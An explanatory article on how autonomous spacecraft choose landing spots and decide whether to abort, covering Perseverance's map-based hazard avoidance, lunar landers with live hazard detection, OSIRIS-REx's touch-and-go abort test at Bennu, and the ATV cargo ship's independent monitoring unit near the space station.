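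The team that mapped the hazards had much sharper pictures, taken from Mars orbit by the HiRISE camera at about 30 cm per pixel. According to USGS's *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation HiRISE DTM Mosaic*, the team based its hazard map on these pictures and an elevation model made from them. Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022) write in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* that the team "identified or inferred" the cliffs, dune fields and rocks from orbital images. The team had to infer some hazards because some dangerous rocks are too small to see even at this resolution.

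The map in JPL's *Jezero's Hazard Map* (2021) shows hazards in red and safer ground in blue and green. The danger of a map cell also depended on the vehicle. Stilley and colleagues estimated that the rover's small helicopter would raise the risk of a rock strike by 0.5 to 1 per cent because of where it was mounted, which is a substantial addition for a landing system that aimed at 99 per cent success.

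The team made a second map, the Safe Targets Map, from which the lander would choose its target. A safe cell surrounded by boulders is a bad target because the lander may miss it. With a permitted error of 60 m, a target is completely safe only if everything within 60 m of it is safe, which means a clear patch about 120 m wide. In the Monte Carlo simulations that Stilley and colleagues describe, the software picked a target from the Safe Targets Map, and the engineers then used the hazard map to judge whether the simulated landing had succeeded.

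The software that chose the target was called Safe Target Selection. Dutta, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*, describe its place in the landing:

1. The vision system supplied the lander's position on the map.
2. Safe Target Selection worked out which part of the Safe Targets Map the lander could still reach.
3. It chose the safest target in that region.
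4. It passed the target to the rocket-landing software inherited from Curiosity, which flew the lander there.

Fuel was one of the limits on the reachable region. About 50 seconds before touchdown, the maximum divert of 600 m required an average sideways speed of 12 m/s, and the lander had to lose all its sideways speed before it landed.

A circle with a radius of 600 m covers only about 3 per cent of an ellipse measuring 8 by 6 km. The lander therefore had to take the best spot near wherever the parachute had brought it, rather than the best spot in Jezero, and the plan worked only if there were safe spots throughout the ellipse. Johnson told Zierler that an ellipse can contain hazards but "can't be fully hazardous".

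Tech Briefs describes the same ability differently, saying the rover could avoid dangerous ground up to about 300 m across, but the two figures are compatible. A lander heading for the middle of such an area has to move 150 m to reach the edge and another 60 m to allow for its landing error. The total of 210 m is well within its reach, even if the nearest edge leads to more dangerous ground.

### How accurately Perseverance landed

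Zheng and colleagues report that Perseverance came down 5 m from its target, against a requirement of 60 m.

Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, explain how the team divided the 60 m of permitted error. One share covered targeting errors, including mistakes in the maps and in the vision system's position estimate. Another covered drift in the lander's position estimate after the vision system stopped, and the rest covered deviations from the planned path. If such errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. A position error of 40 m would then leave about 45 m for everything else, since 40² + 45² is close to 60².

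Shortly before the landing, the team's best estimate of the accuracy, based on data from the flight to Mars, was 33 m. Afterwards, the team used the landing data to revise the estimate to 8.53 m or better, and pictures from Mars showed that the distance was 5 m.

A single landing cannot show that 5 m is typical, because two larger errors in opposite directions could have produced the same result by luck. The 8.53 m figure makes this less likely because it came from analysing the separate errors rather than from the final distance. It is also more useful for planning the next landing.

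The 5 m figure measures only how close the lander came to its target, but the target itself also seems to have been a good one. SpaceNews reports that the rover landed about 1.7 km from the centre of the ellipse, in an area that Allen Chen called "relatively rugged", and came to rest on flat ground with a tilt of about 1.2 degrees.

The landing is much weaker evidence for the claimed 99 per cent success rate. The team estimated that a lander without the new system would have succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, so one success was likely either way. Support for the 99 per cent figure still comes mainly from the hazard map and the simulations.

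### What the software could not do

Perseverance could not abort its landing. By the time the software picked a target, the lander was 2 km above the ground and about to separate from its parachute, with enough propellant for less than a minute of powered flight. Reaching orbit would have required a speed of about 3.5 km/s.

A lander that cannot abort needs a map that ranks unsafe ground by how dangerous it is. A simple division into "safe" and "unsafe" is enough for a spacecraft with abort authority, because it can leave if it finds nothing safe. But if a lander must come down and every cell within reach is unsafe, a yes-or-no map does not distinguish a gentle slope from a cliff. Safe Target Selection looked for the safest reachable target, so it could still give a useful answer when nothing nearby was good.

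The software also could not assess the terrain during descent, so it could choose only from places that people had already rated. If the team had missed a boulder, the software could have steered the lander onto it.

According to Johnson's slides, the new system had a simple connection to the older landing system that "does no harm", and the vehicle "can still land without TRN". If the vision system had failed to find a position, the spacecraft would by default have landed using Curiosity's method, without steering around hazards. By the estimate above, that would have worked about 85 per cent of the time. During the actual landing, the spacecraft sent the message "LVS Valid". *CMU Robotics Alumnus Leads Development of Critical Landing Technology* (Tobin, 2021) explains that this meant the vision system had worked.

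The vision system could also have been confident and wrong. If it had placed the lander 500 m from its true position, the lander would have steered toward a spot identified as safe and come down 500 m away from it. That would be bad, but probably not much worse than having no vision system, since the lander would have come down at a more or less arbitrary point in either case. The 600 m limit also kept it from flying to a distant cliff. So "does no harm" seems roughly right even when the position estimate is wrong, provided the older system still controlled the height and speed of the landing.

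A lander loses this protection when it depends on its cameras for more than its position. In 2023, Johnson was working on a design for a lander that would collect Perseverance's samples. Its vision system would also supply altitude and speed, and Johnson told Zierler, "You can't land without it". A 500 m map error sends a lander to the wrong place, but an altitude error of even 50 m can make it hit the ground at full speed or run out of fuel above it. The project would therefore have needed much stronger evidence before flight, even though the cameras and much of the software were similar.

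### Rating the ground on the way down

Perseverance used terrain-relative navigation to work out its position from the terrain below, then avoided hazards such as boulders using a map on which people had already marked them. JPL promoted the system as "a Neil Armstrong for Mars", after the astronaut who took over from Apollo 11's computer and flew past a boulder field. The comparison is a little generous, because Armstrong spotted the boulders himself through the window.

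Live hazard detection is closer to what Armstrong did. According to Johnson, JPL became more interested in it after NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 and engineers worried that the spacecraft had landed on a rock. Johnson then worked on a NASA project for crewed Moon landers that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. But he told Zierler in 2023 that JPL had not yet used live hazard detection on any of its missions.

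The limits of lunar maps show why people want landers to detect hazards during descent. *Building Lunar Maps for Terrain Relative Navigation and Hazard Detection Applications*, by Restrepo, Petro and colleagues, reviews the available maps. The sharpest orbital camera it describes has a resolution of about 50 cm per pixel, and about half that sharpness near the poles, where the light is poor. Elevation models made from its pictures have a resolution of 2 m and are blank where the ground is in shadow. The laser altimeter on the same orbiter works in the dark, but near the south pole only about 10 per cent of the 5 m cells in its map contain a measurement, and software interpolates the rest. Such a map can show a crater wall but not a rock as high as a lander's legs.

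Lidar measures the height of the ground directly and supplies its own light. As the lander descends, the software turns the measurements into a small elevation map. It then checks how far the vehicle would tilt at each possible landing point and whether a rock could strike its underside there.

For the tilt, *Real-Time Stochastic Terrain Mapping and Processing for Autonomous Safe Landing* (2024) uses a simple formula. Imagine a lander standing on three pads that form a triangle. If one pad rests on a rock and is higher than the other two by Δz, the lander tips about the line between those two. The angle is

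slope = sin⁻¹(Δz ÷ h)

where h is the distance from the raised pad to that line. If h is 3 m, a rock 50 cm high tilts the lander by almost 10 degrees. On ground that already slopes by 10 degrees in the same direction, the total is about 20 degrees, so a rock that is harmless on a plain can be dangerous on a hillside. The software has to repeat the check for different positions and orientations of the lander, because a small shift can put a pad on a rock or take it off.

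The software then picks one of the points that pass. *Optimizing Terrain Mapping and Landing Site Detection for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) describes a method that marks every cell as safe or unsafe and calculates how far each safe cell is from the nearest unsafe one. It ranks cells in the middle of the largest clear areas highest, with some preference for those near the planned site. This deals with landing error in much the same way as a Safe Targets Map, but the software does it in seconds.

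Lidar measures the shape of the ground but not its strength, so a deep bowl of soft dust can look like an ideal landing site. Johnson said landers "need to not land in places" with such bowls, which means people still have to choose the general area well.

### Landers that have done it on the Moon

The Moon has no air, so landers there use rockets all the way down. This lets them hover and examine the ground before landing, an option Perseverance did not use. In December 2013, China's Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 m above the surface while a laser scanner measured the ground below, then moved sideways to a clear spot and descended. Chang'e 4 used the same approach in January 2019 on the far side of the Moon, where a lander has no direct radio contact with Earth.

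A lander can hover to examine the ground, but only briefly, because hovering uses propellant. Lunar gravity adds 1.62 m/s of downward speed every second, so a 20-second hover uses about 32 m/s of delta-v, more than the Deep Impact impactor's entire supply. On Mars, the same hover would use about 74 m/s.

A hovering lander also cannot easily abort and return to orbit. It must lose about 1.7 km/s to descend from low lunar orbit and would need to gain as much to return. Robotic landers generally do not carry that much extra propellant, so hovering only delays the choice of where to land.

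India's Chandrayaan-3, which landed in August 2023, had a landing area of about 4 by 2.5 km. Its predecessor, which crashed in 2019, had aimed for a patch about 500 m square. A larger area gives a lander more places to come down if the earlier part of the descent goes badly. But it also contains more ground that people have not examined closely, so checking for hazards during the descent becomes more important. Chandrayaan-3 hovered about 150 m up while its software checked camera pictures for hazards.

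Japan's SLIM, which landed in January 2024, first matched craters in its pictures to a stored map, much as Perseverance had done. It was then supposed to look for obstacles in the last 50 m or so. Japan's space agency estimated that SLIM was within about 10 m of its intended position at that height. Then one of its two main engines lost most of its thrust. The software detected the problem and continued the descent on the other engine, since there was no better option, and the lander drifted sideways. It came to rest about 55 m from the target and tipped onto its nose. The landing is good evidence that map matching works, but it provides very little evidence about SLIM's obstacle avoidance because the outcome was determined by the engine failure.

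Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed upright on the Moon in March 2025, within 100 m of its target, using both map matching and live hazard avoidance. Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls it the first completely successful commercial Moon landing. Blue Ghost's landing is a better test of the combined approach than SLIM's because nothing else went badly wrong. But its target area was a fairly flat lava plain, so the landing is weaker evidence of how the approach would work on rugged ground. Firefly now plans a landing near the south pole, where long shadows make camera images harder to use.

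The Griffin lander may provide another test soon. NASA (2026) reported in October that it had passed a series of tests at JPL, and ESA's *LandCam-X* (2026) lists its launch as scheduled for later that year. Griffin carries a European camera that will photograph the surface during the descent while the lander records its own position, speed and orientation. Engineers will be able to replay the landing on Earth and see how well other navigation software would have done. NASA is also developing its own landing system, which NASA's *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026) shows flying on a drone in August.

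Adding sensors to a lander adds ways for it to fail. Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lander, advises designers in *Landing is only the beginning* (2026) to plan for sensor failures as well as normal performance. For live hazard detection, this means deciding beforehand where the lander should go if its scanner returns no data. The obvious default is to continue to the planned site, as Perseverance would have done without its vision system. That is reasonable if people chose the site because it looked safe from orbit, but much less so if they accepted rough ground because they expected the scanner to work.

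### What people can approve beforehand

With a stored map, people can approve the possible landing spots in advance. Perseverance's team did not know which spot the lander would choose, but every candidate was in a file months before the landing, so they could examine them all. Geologists could argue about a particular dune field, and engineers could change its rating and rerun the simulations.

With live detection, people approve a rule, which can limit slope, rock height, how far the lander may move and how long it may hover. They cannot inspect the map the rule will use, because that map does not exist until the lander is a short distance above the ground. They therefore need evidence that the rule works on ground they have never seen, which is hard to get because the available maps lack the small rocks that matter. To address this, the 2024 terrain-mapping paper scattered artificial rocks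 over ten patches of real Martian terrain. Restrepo and colleagues are preparing detailed lunar terrain for the same kind of testing. If the artificial rocks are smaller or sparser than the real ones, a system can do well in every test and still be unsafe.

A stored map can be wrong or out of date, and the lander cannot detect this. Restrepo and colleagues note that a position found by map matching can be no more accurate than the map, and they recommend building each map to match the lighting expected during the landing. Near the lunar poles, a small change in the Sun's angle changes the shadows a great deal, so a delayed landing could make an approved map much less useful, though it would not affect a lidar scan.

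For these reasons, it makes sense to let people choose the region and the lander choose the exact spot. People can use the orbital map to rule out cliffs, craters and suspicious dust, and the lander can scan what remains for rocks as it descends. The lander should then need only a short move at the end, which saves propellant and limits the harm from a bad reading. The team did without the live scan at Jezero because it judged that the orbital pictures and its estimates of the rocks they could not show were good enough together. Where the pictures are worse or the lander is less sturdy, the lander will have to make more of the decision.

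## How OSIRIS-REx decided whether to touch the asteroid

Unlike a Mars lander, OSIRIS-REx could leave if it found no safe place to touch. During its descent to Bennu on 20 October 2020, its software used two burns to steer toward a chosen spot. At 5 m above the surface, the software had to either continue the descent or fire the thrusters to back away.

OSIRIS-REx launched in 2016 without the hazard map test it later used to make the final decision about whether to touch Bennu. The team added the test after the spacecraft arrived because the asteroid was much rougher than expected.

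### Why the team stopped relying on lidar

Before launch, astronomers had measured how quickly Bennu's surface warms and cools. The surface behaved like fine-grained ground on Earth, so the team expected large beach-like areas, according to Burns and Lauretta. The engineers therefore required the spacecraft to touch within 25 m of a chosen point with 98.3 per cent confidence, which allowed a larger miss about once in 60 attempts.

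*OSIRIS-REx Touch-And-Go (TAG) Navigation Performance* (Berry, Antreasian and colleagues, 2015) describes the original guidance, which used only two lidar readings. The first was the time when the distance to the surface fell below a preset value, which showed whether the spacecraft was ahead of or behind its planned position. The second was the distance to the surface shortly before the next burn, which showed whether the spacecraft was too high or too low. A formula prepared on Earth turned these two errors into corrections for the last two burns.

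This method was simple, but it could not measure sideways error well. It also assumed the ground had roughly the expected height. The simulations allowed for bumps of 3.3 m, or 7.8 m if Bennu turned out to be as rough as Itokawa, an asteroid a Japanese probe had visited in 2005.

The OSIRIS-REx team found boulders on the asteroid the size of cars and even multi-storey buildings (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis*). When a lidar beam crosses a boulder, the measured distance changes suddenly even though the spacecraft's path does not. Burns and Lauretta report that these variations made the results of lidar guidance unpredictable. Engineers also worried that the mixture of bright and dark rocks would disrupt the lidar's automatic sensitivity control.

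The clear patches were small too, though sources disagree about how small. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, 2020) gives the largest hazard-free sites a radius of 8 m, while Burns and Lauretta (2025) give a radius of only 4 m. Moreau and colleagues describe the best site as about 8 m in diameter, which agrees with the smaller figure. The 8 m radius may be a diameter mistaken for a radius, or later pictures may have revealed more hazards.

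The original accuracy was too low in either case. If the spacecraft had only just met the 25 m requirement, with errors equally likely in every direction, it would have touched inside a circle of radius 8 m about one time in three, and inside one of radius 4 m about one time in ten.

The spacecraft already carried NFT, which the project had added as a backup during development because lidar deliveries were late. NFT could measure sideways errors as well as height, so the team made it the main system. The team also used flight data to improve its models of the thrusters and of the tiny forces from sunlight and the spacecraft's own heat.

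Together, these changes roughly halved the simulated 3-sigma error at contact, from 17–20 m before launch to 8.1 m at Nightingale, the site the team eventually chose. Moreau and colleagues describe NFT as ten times as accurate as lidar, which is closer to the flight result than to these forecasts.

An error of 8.1 m was still too large for the clear area at Nightingale, so the team wrote a software patch that would let the spacecraft back away if it was about to touch a dangerous spot.

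### The descent

OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) gives the plan for the day. TAG stands for "touch-and-go". The heights are approximate.

| Time before contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | Spacecraft leaves its orbit, 1 km from Bennu |
| 4 h 2 min | Sampling arm starts to extend |
| 2 h 56 min | Camera starts taking pictures for NFT |
| 43 min | Spacecraft turns to the orientation it will keep until contact |
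| 23 min | NFT predicts the spacecraft's position and speed at Checkpoint and adjusts the next two burns |
| 22 min | Checkpoint burn, 125 m above the site |
| 11 min | Matchpoint burn, 54 m above the site |
| 9 min | NFT predicts the point of contact |
| 1 min | Software compares the prediction with the hazard map, 5 m above the site |

May, Sutter and colleagues (2014) explain in *OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Mission Design for Asteroid Sample Collection* that the spacecraft would have stayed in orbit without a final upload of commands. The first four hours, from orbit to Checkpoint, were also passively safe, because the spacecraft would have missed Bennu if the Checkpoint burn had failed.

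During this time, NFT calculated the spacecraft's position using a catalogue of surface features that the team had made from earlier pictures. According to *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking at Asteroid Bennu* (2022), the features came from three-dimensional models of small patches of ground. NFT drew each feature as it should look from the spacecraft's expected position, then searched the latest picture for the best match. Perseverance's vision system later redrew each picture to look like its map instead.

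NFT then fed the matches into a Kalman filter, the same general method Perseverance used, to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity. From these estimates, it predicted the spacecraft's position and velocity at Checkpoint. The guidance software used this prediction to adjust both remaining burns.

In simulations by Berry and colleagues, the spacecraft's position just before the Checkpoint burn had a 3-sigma error of about 50 m in one direction. NFT could measure the position to about 2 m, so the burns could remove most of that error. But NFT's velocity estimate could still be wrong by 2.9 mm/s, which produces a position error of almost 4 m over 22 minutes, and the burns added errors of their own.

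The Checkpoint burn sent the spacecraft toward the surface. The Matchpoint burn slowed the descent and matched the spacecraft's sideways motion to that of the ground as Bennu turned. The target speed at contact was 10 cm/s, with limits of 8 and 12 cm/s. A slower contact might have been too brief to collect a sample, and a faster one could have tipped the spacecraft too far.

After Matchpoint, the spacecraft fell freely and made no more course corrections. Bennu's gravity is so weak that it added only about 5 cm/s to the spacecraft's speed over the last 11 minutes. May and colleagues explain that the design avoided unnecessary thruster firings in this phase, partly to keep unburnt propellant off the sample site.

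But the camera kept taking pictures, and NFT kept refining its prediction of the point of contact. Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues report in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that NFT needed maps with millimetre-scale detail near the surface, mainly to predict the time of contact. The spacecraft had to fly low over the site beforehand to take the pictures for these maps.

The team expected the predicted contact point to have a 3-sigma error of no more than 1.27 m by the time the spacecraft was 5 m above the surface. The spacecraft could therefore predict its contact point about six times more accurately than it could control it. This allowed the team to accept a site smaller than their aiming error, because the spacecraft would detect a bad aim and abort before contact.

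### The test at 5 m

The original design included a simple abort test, in which the spacecraft would back away if the predicted contact point was too far from the centre of the site. Berry and colleagues describe this as protection against an unexpected event that sent the spacecraft far off course. It was a poor way to avoid boulders, because a point 3 m from the centre may be next to a large rock while a point 10 m from it is flat.

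The new test used four inputs:

- the predicted point of contact;
- the uncertainty of that prediction;
- the hazard map, in which the team had marked places where the spacecraft could tip over or hit a boulder while backing away;
- the highest probability of unsafe contact that the team would accept.

Burns and Lauretta describe the test as a check on whether the predicted point was in a hazardous area. The calculation was a little more complicated, because the prediction could be wrong. The software treated it as a spread of possible contact points, most likely near the middle and less likely farther out. It then added up the part of that spread that fell on hazardous cells:

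probability of unsafe contact = sum of the probabilities of touching each hazardous cell

If the total exceeded the threshold, the spacecraft would wave off by firing its back-away burn early. Otherwise it would continue.

Suppose all the ground beyond a straight line is hazardous. With a 3-sigma error of 1.27 m, one sigma is about 42 cm. If the predicted contact point is exactly on the line, the probability of unsafe contact is 50 per cent. The probability falls to 16 per cent if the point is 42 cm inside the safe area, about 2 per cent at 85 cm, and about 0.1 per cent at 1.27 m.

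The spacecraft could therefore wave off even if the predicted point was on safe ground but too close to a hazard. It could also continue toward a hazard if the hazard was small enough. With the same uncertainty, a hazardous patch 10 cm square contributes less than 1 per cent even when the predicted point is directly on it. The maps by Berry and colleagues mark safe ground that would trigger a wave-off in yellow and hazards too small to trigger one in pink.

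Burns and Lauretta estimated the chance of a wave-off at Nightingale to be less than 8 per cent. This figure helps make sense of the disagreement about the size of the clear patches. With an aiming error of 8.1 m, roughly 1 per cent of attempts would fall outside a circle of radius 8 m, and about a third outside one of radius 4 m. The published estimate lies between these two figures, presumably because the ground just outside the fully clear patch had both safe and hazardous spots.

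The test did not consider whether the contact point had enough fine material for a good sample, though the team had considered this when choosing the site. The spacecraft also did not search its descent images for new hazards. Like Perseverance, it relied on a map that people had prepared. In the 2020 analysis, that map did not yet include rocks that could damage the sampling head, but the team planned to add them.

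The test also depended on NFT estimating its own error accurately. If NFT had been wrong by 5 m but had estimated its error at 1 m, the software would have checked the wrong part of the map. An independent lidar measurement could have helped reveal such a mistake, at least in height. But Getzandanner and colleagues write that the spacecraft's processor could not run NFT and process the lidar data at the same time. They recommend that future missions use both.

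Waiting until 5 m to decide gave NFT more images to work with, but it made an abort riskier. Getzandanner and colleagues warn that thruster exhaust from that height could have disturbed Nightingale and forced the team to use its backup site. The spacecraft could make three attempts, but a false abort might have lost the team its preferred site as well as time.

### Other ways the descent could have ended

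The hazard map test was the last of several checks that could end the descent. In the 2014 design that May and colleagues describe, once the spacecraft was in its final orientation, it would abandon the descent and back away if fault protection found anything outside its limits. After the Checkpoint burn, fault protection also checked whether the spacecraft was staying within a safe corridor as it descended.

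That design used lidar as the main sensor and NFT as the backup. It does not specify what would happen if NFT lost its position estimate, for example because the camera failed or the pictures stopped matching the catalogue. Under the general rule, the spacecraft would probably have backed away, but the danger would have depended on when the failure occurred.

If the spacecraft had lost its estimate before the Checkpoint burn, it would not have had a good correction for its next two burns. It was still on a path that missed Bennu, so the simplest safe response was to skip the Checkpoint burn. After that burn, the spacecraft was heading for the surface and would have made contact unless it was commanded to leave.

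Losing NFT after Matchpoint would not have changed the path, since the spacecraft had already made its last correction, but the software would have had no new information for the test at 5 m. A Kalman filter can keep predicting without new pictures, though its estimated uncertainty should grow. If the predicted contact point is at the centre of a clear circle of radius 4 m with hazards all around it, the probability of unsafe contact is practically zero when one sigma is 42 cm, but about 3 per cent at 1.5 m and 14 per cent at 2 m. If the filter had kept running, the test would therefore have become more likely to trigger a wave-off as the prediction got worse, as a good abort rule should.

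The spacecraft had a separate response for faults serious enough to cause safe mode. Moreau and colleagues write that near Bennu, even the small thruster firings that steady a spacecraft in safe mode could change its speed by 1–2 cm/s, enough in the worst case to make it hit the asteroid within 12 hours. People might have needed a day or more to work out whether the new path was safe.

The team therefore programmed the spacecraft to burn toward the Sun after entering safe mode, so that it would drift away from Bennu. The path toward the Sun was always clear because the team never flew the spacecraft behind the asteroid as seen from the Sun. But navigators had to prepare a way back to Bennu for every phase of the mission.

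The spacecraft also needed to leave after a successful contact. Accelerometers and switches in the arm would detect the touch, and a timer would then start the back-away burn. Berry and colleagues planned a burn of 70 cm/s in 2020, more than three times Bennu's escape speed of about 20 cm/s, which left a large margin in case the contact went badly.

### What happened at Nightingale

As the spacecraft descended, the team listened to updates on the probability of an abort, each 18.5 minutes old by the time it arrived. The onboard Natural Feature Tracking (NFT) system calculated a 0 per cent probability of unsafe contact, according to Getzandanner and colleagues, so the spacecraft continued.

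OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu within 1 m of its target. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*, found that the contact point was 3.5 cm from where Natural Feature Tracking (NFT) had predicted and that the predicted time was off by 1.4 seconds. For a spacecraft descending at 10 cm/s, that timing error corresponds to 14 cm of height. Every feature in the catalogue had scored comfortably above the software's minimum for a match.

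These errors were much smaller than the team had allowed for. If the aiming error had been 8.1 m (3-sigma) in every direction, the spacecraft would have come within 1 m of its target about once in 15 attempts. If the prediction error had been 1.27 m, the prediction would have been within 3.5 cm about once in 300 attempts. The team may have been lucky, but its estimates were probably too cautious. Berry and colleagues had described the 1.27 m figure as conservative when they used it to compare sites.

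The flight is good evidence that NFT could steer the spacecraft and predict where it would touch. It is much weaker evidence that the abort would have worked, because the spacecraft never came close to needing to abort.

Bennu's surface surprised the team after the software had made its decision. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos* gives the contact time as about 6 seconds. Burns and Lauretta report that the sampling head sank up to half a metre into the surface and that contact threw up a large shower of particles. The hazard map showed where the boulders were, but the test had no measurement of how firmly the ground would resist the spacecraft.

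The head collected so much material that a rock wedged its flap open, and some of the sample leaked into space. Weighing the sample would have required moving the arm and spinning the spacecraft, which would have made the leak worse, so the team cancelled the measurement and stored the head early. In September 2023, the spacecraft delivered 121.6 g to Earth, about twice the required 60 g.

### What the team plans to change at Apophis

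The same spacecraft, renamed OSIRIS-APEX, is on its way to Apophis, an asteroid about 340 m across. Apophis will pass about 31,000 km above Earth on 13 April 2029, and the spacecraft should reach it roughly two months later. Moreau and colleagues plan to use NFT for most of the visit, rather than only during a few hours of descent.

At Bennu, OSIRIS-REx usually relied on people to work out where it was. It sent pictures to Earth, navigators calculated its path, and about 24 hours later the team uploaded an updated prediction. Many people worked in two shifts, six days a week, for much of the two-year visit. The Apophis team will have about two-thirds of the budget for equivalent work.

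Apophis also turns more slowly, about once every 30 hours, and wobbles. The spacecraft will have to observe it for short periods every few hours instead of mapping it in one five-hour session, so its cameras must be pointed accurately almost all the time.

The plan is for NFT to update the spacecraft's position estimate every two or three hours, and for the spacecraft to use the updates to point its instruments. In a simulation of one mapping phase, the spacecraft covered 82 per cent of Apophis with onboard updates. With two updates a week from Earth, it covered 42 per cent, short of the required 70 per cent.

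NFT will need some changes because it worked within about 1 km of the surface at Bennu, but at Apophis it will have to work from as far as 10–15 km. At those distances, it will treat the whole asteroid as a single feature and match a drawing of its sunlit shape to the picture. This resembles Deep Impact's use of the center of brightness, except that the drawing can account for shadows.

People will still design the burns and upload a predicted path about once a week. The spacecraft can fall back on that path if the onboard system fails. But giving NFT control over pointing creates a safety problem that the Bennu descent largely avoided. The spacecraft's orientation at Apophis will depend on what NFT calculates, so it will be harder to check beforehand than the orientations at Bennu, which people had fixed in advance. The team is considering changes to fault protection to keep the spacecraft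 safe if the software or a camera fails.

The team wants to make burns easier to check by reusing a method from the Bennu descent. At Checkpoint and Matchpoint, the spacecraft stayed in one orientation and fired thrusters along three directions in turn. With this method, people can approve the orientation early and later change only the length of each firing. The burns are slightly less accurate, but the method could save a lot of work over 100 or more manoeuvres.

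The team has also decided to remove the burn toward the Sun from safe mode, so navigators won't have to prepare as many return paths. The team estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a safe-mode event would send the spacecraft onto a dangerous path during the whole Bennu visit, and the spacecraft has entered safe mode only once since launch. That estimate may not apply exactly to a smaller, more irregular asteroid, but the spacecraft has already delivered its sample, and the team is willing to accept more risk on a second mission.

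## How automated cargo ships break off an approach to the space station

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which made five supply flights to the International Space Station starting in 2008, had a separate computer to decide whether to break off an approach. While the main computers flew the ship, the Monitoring and Safing Unit (MSU) checked where it was going, and could disconnect the main system and start a collision avoidance manoeuvre (CAM). On OSIRIS-REx, the same software steered the spacecraft at Bennu and decided whether it should leave, so a large enough navigation error could have caused both to go wrong.

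ATV weighed about 20 tonnes and docked with a crewed station, so a collision could have killed astronauts. The station's partners had already agreed on how any new ship must behave near it.

### The station's rules for visitors

Most of the rules date from the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed building cargo ships. *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015) traces them to earlier projects, including an uncrewed American cargo vehicle that never flew. NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) covers newly designed ships but exempts the Space Shuttle, Soyuz and Progress.

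The rules set up two zones. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, extends 2 km ahead of and behind the station and 1 km in the other directions, according to *ATV Separation and Departure Strategy from Uncontrolled International Space Station* (Bergez, Mongrard and colleagues). The text of *Getting in Your Space* (Reesman and Rogers, 2018) gives twice these dimensions, but its diagram agrees with the smaller figures. The inner zone is a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m, which a ship may enter only with approval and along an agreed corridor.

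The size of the ellipsoid is a compromise. A large zone leaves more room for error but may extend beyond the range of the radio link between ship and station, while a small zone can turn a minor change in the analysis into a safety problem. The zone also helps determine who is in command. Visiting ships fly from their own control centres, and Lane notes that a single command structure has to take over at some point.

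According to Reesman and Rogers, a CAM must take the ship out of the ellipsoid within 90 minutes and leave it on a path that is passively safe for 24 hours. That gives controllers a day to work out what went wrong and plan the next burn.

ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) explains that the ATV had to be able to dock after any one failure and remain safe for the crew and the station after any two. One failure therefore did not have to end the approach, but after a second, the ship could abandon the docking as long as it could still leave.

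### The funnel and the hold points

ATV navigated by itself from about 40 km away. De Pasquale explains in *ATV Jules Verne* that ATV compared the GPS signals reaching its receivers with those reaching the station's, which cancelled errors common to both and gave its relative position to within 5 m. Close to the station, GPS signals bounce off the structure, so ATV switched to lasers for the last 250 m.

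Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle carried two kinds of laser instrument. The videometer lit up reflectors on the back of the station and worked out distance and direction from the pattern of light spots. The main computers used these measurements to steer the ship. The telegoniometer used a different wavelength and timed its pulses, as a radar does. Its measurements went to Flight Control Monitoring, a separate onboard function that checked the ship's path and speed.

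During this last stretch, ATV had to stay inside an imaginary funnel that narrowed toward the docking port, and to follow a set closing speed for each distance. De Pasquale gives the funnel's angle as 4 degrees. If that is measured from the centre line, the ship could be 17 m off the line at a distance of 250 m, but only 1.4 m off at 20 m. The funnel could narrow because measurement errors shrank from a few metres at 250 m to a few millimetres at contact.

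The ship also stopped at fixed hold points. Spaceflight Now's *ATV/Jules Verne Rendezvous and Docking Timeline* (2008) gives the plan for the first docking:

| Distance behind the station | Length of stop | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 km | 32 min | Lights and Russian radar switched on |
| 249 m | 37 min | Laser instruments switched on; "GO" decision |
| 19 m | 15 min | Ship lined up with the port; "GO" decision |
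| 11 m | 5 min | Final "GO" decision |

Controllers in Toulouse, France, made the decisions after comparing the ship's position with limits the partners had agreed on. Without a "GO", the ship waited by default. Between hold points, it needed no further permission. ATV needed three "GO"s in the last hour and a half, while the OSIRIS-REx team gave only one for a descent of more than four hours.

Orbital Express, a 2007 American test of satellite servicing, made this kind of permission adjustable. Reesman and Rogers explain that operators could enforce all of the planned stopping points, only the major ones, or none. Combining these settings with different activities gave seven levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people approved every action, and at the highest, the spacecraft could run several sequences without contact with the ground.

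### The computer that watched

ATV's main computer consisted of three identical computers that checked one another, according to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). This protected the ship if one of them failed, but all three ran the same software, so a programming mistake could have affected them all in the same way.

The ship therefore had several layers of protection. Ordinary fault protection came first and could often deal with a failure without interrupting the approach. If the ship strayed outside its limits, the monitoring software could trigger an Escape, a burn that used the main system to fly the ship away. The MSU was the last layer, for cases in which the main system had failed or was itself the danger. It worked like this:

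1. It compared the ship's position, speed and angle of approach, and the main computer's performance, with preset limits.
2. If it found a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it cut off the main system.
3. It fired the CAM using its own set of thrusters.
4. It turned the solar panels toward the Sun and left the ship in "survival" mode, ATV's version of safe mode.

The second step matters because a faulty main computer could otherwise have kept firing thrusters against the CAM.

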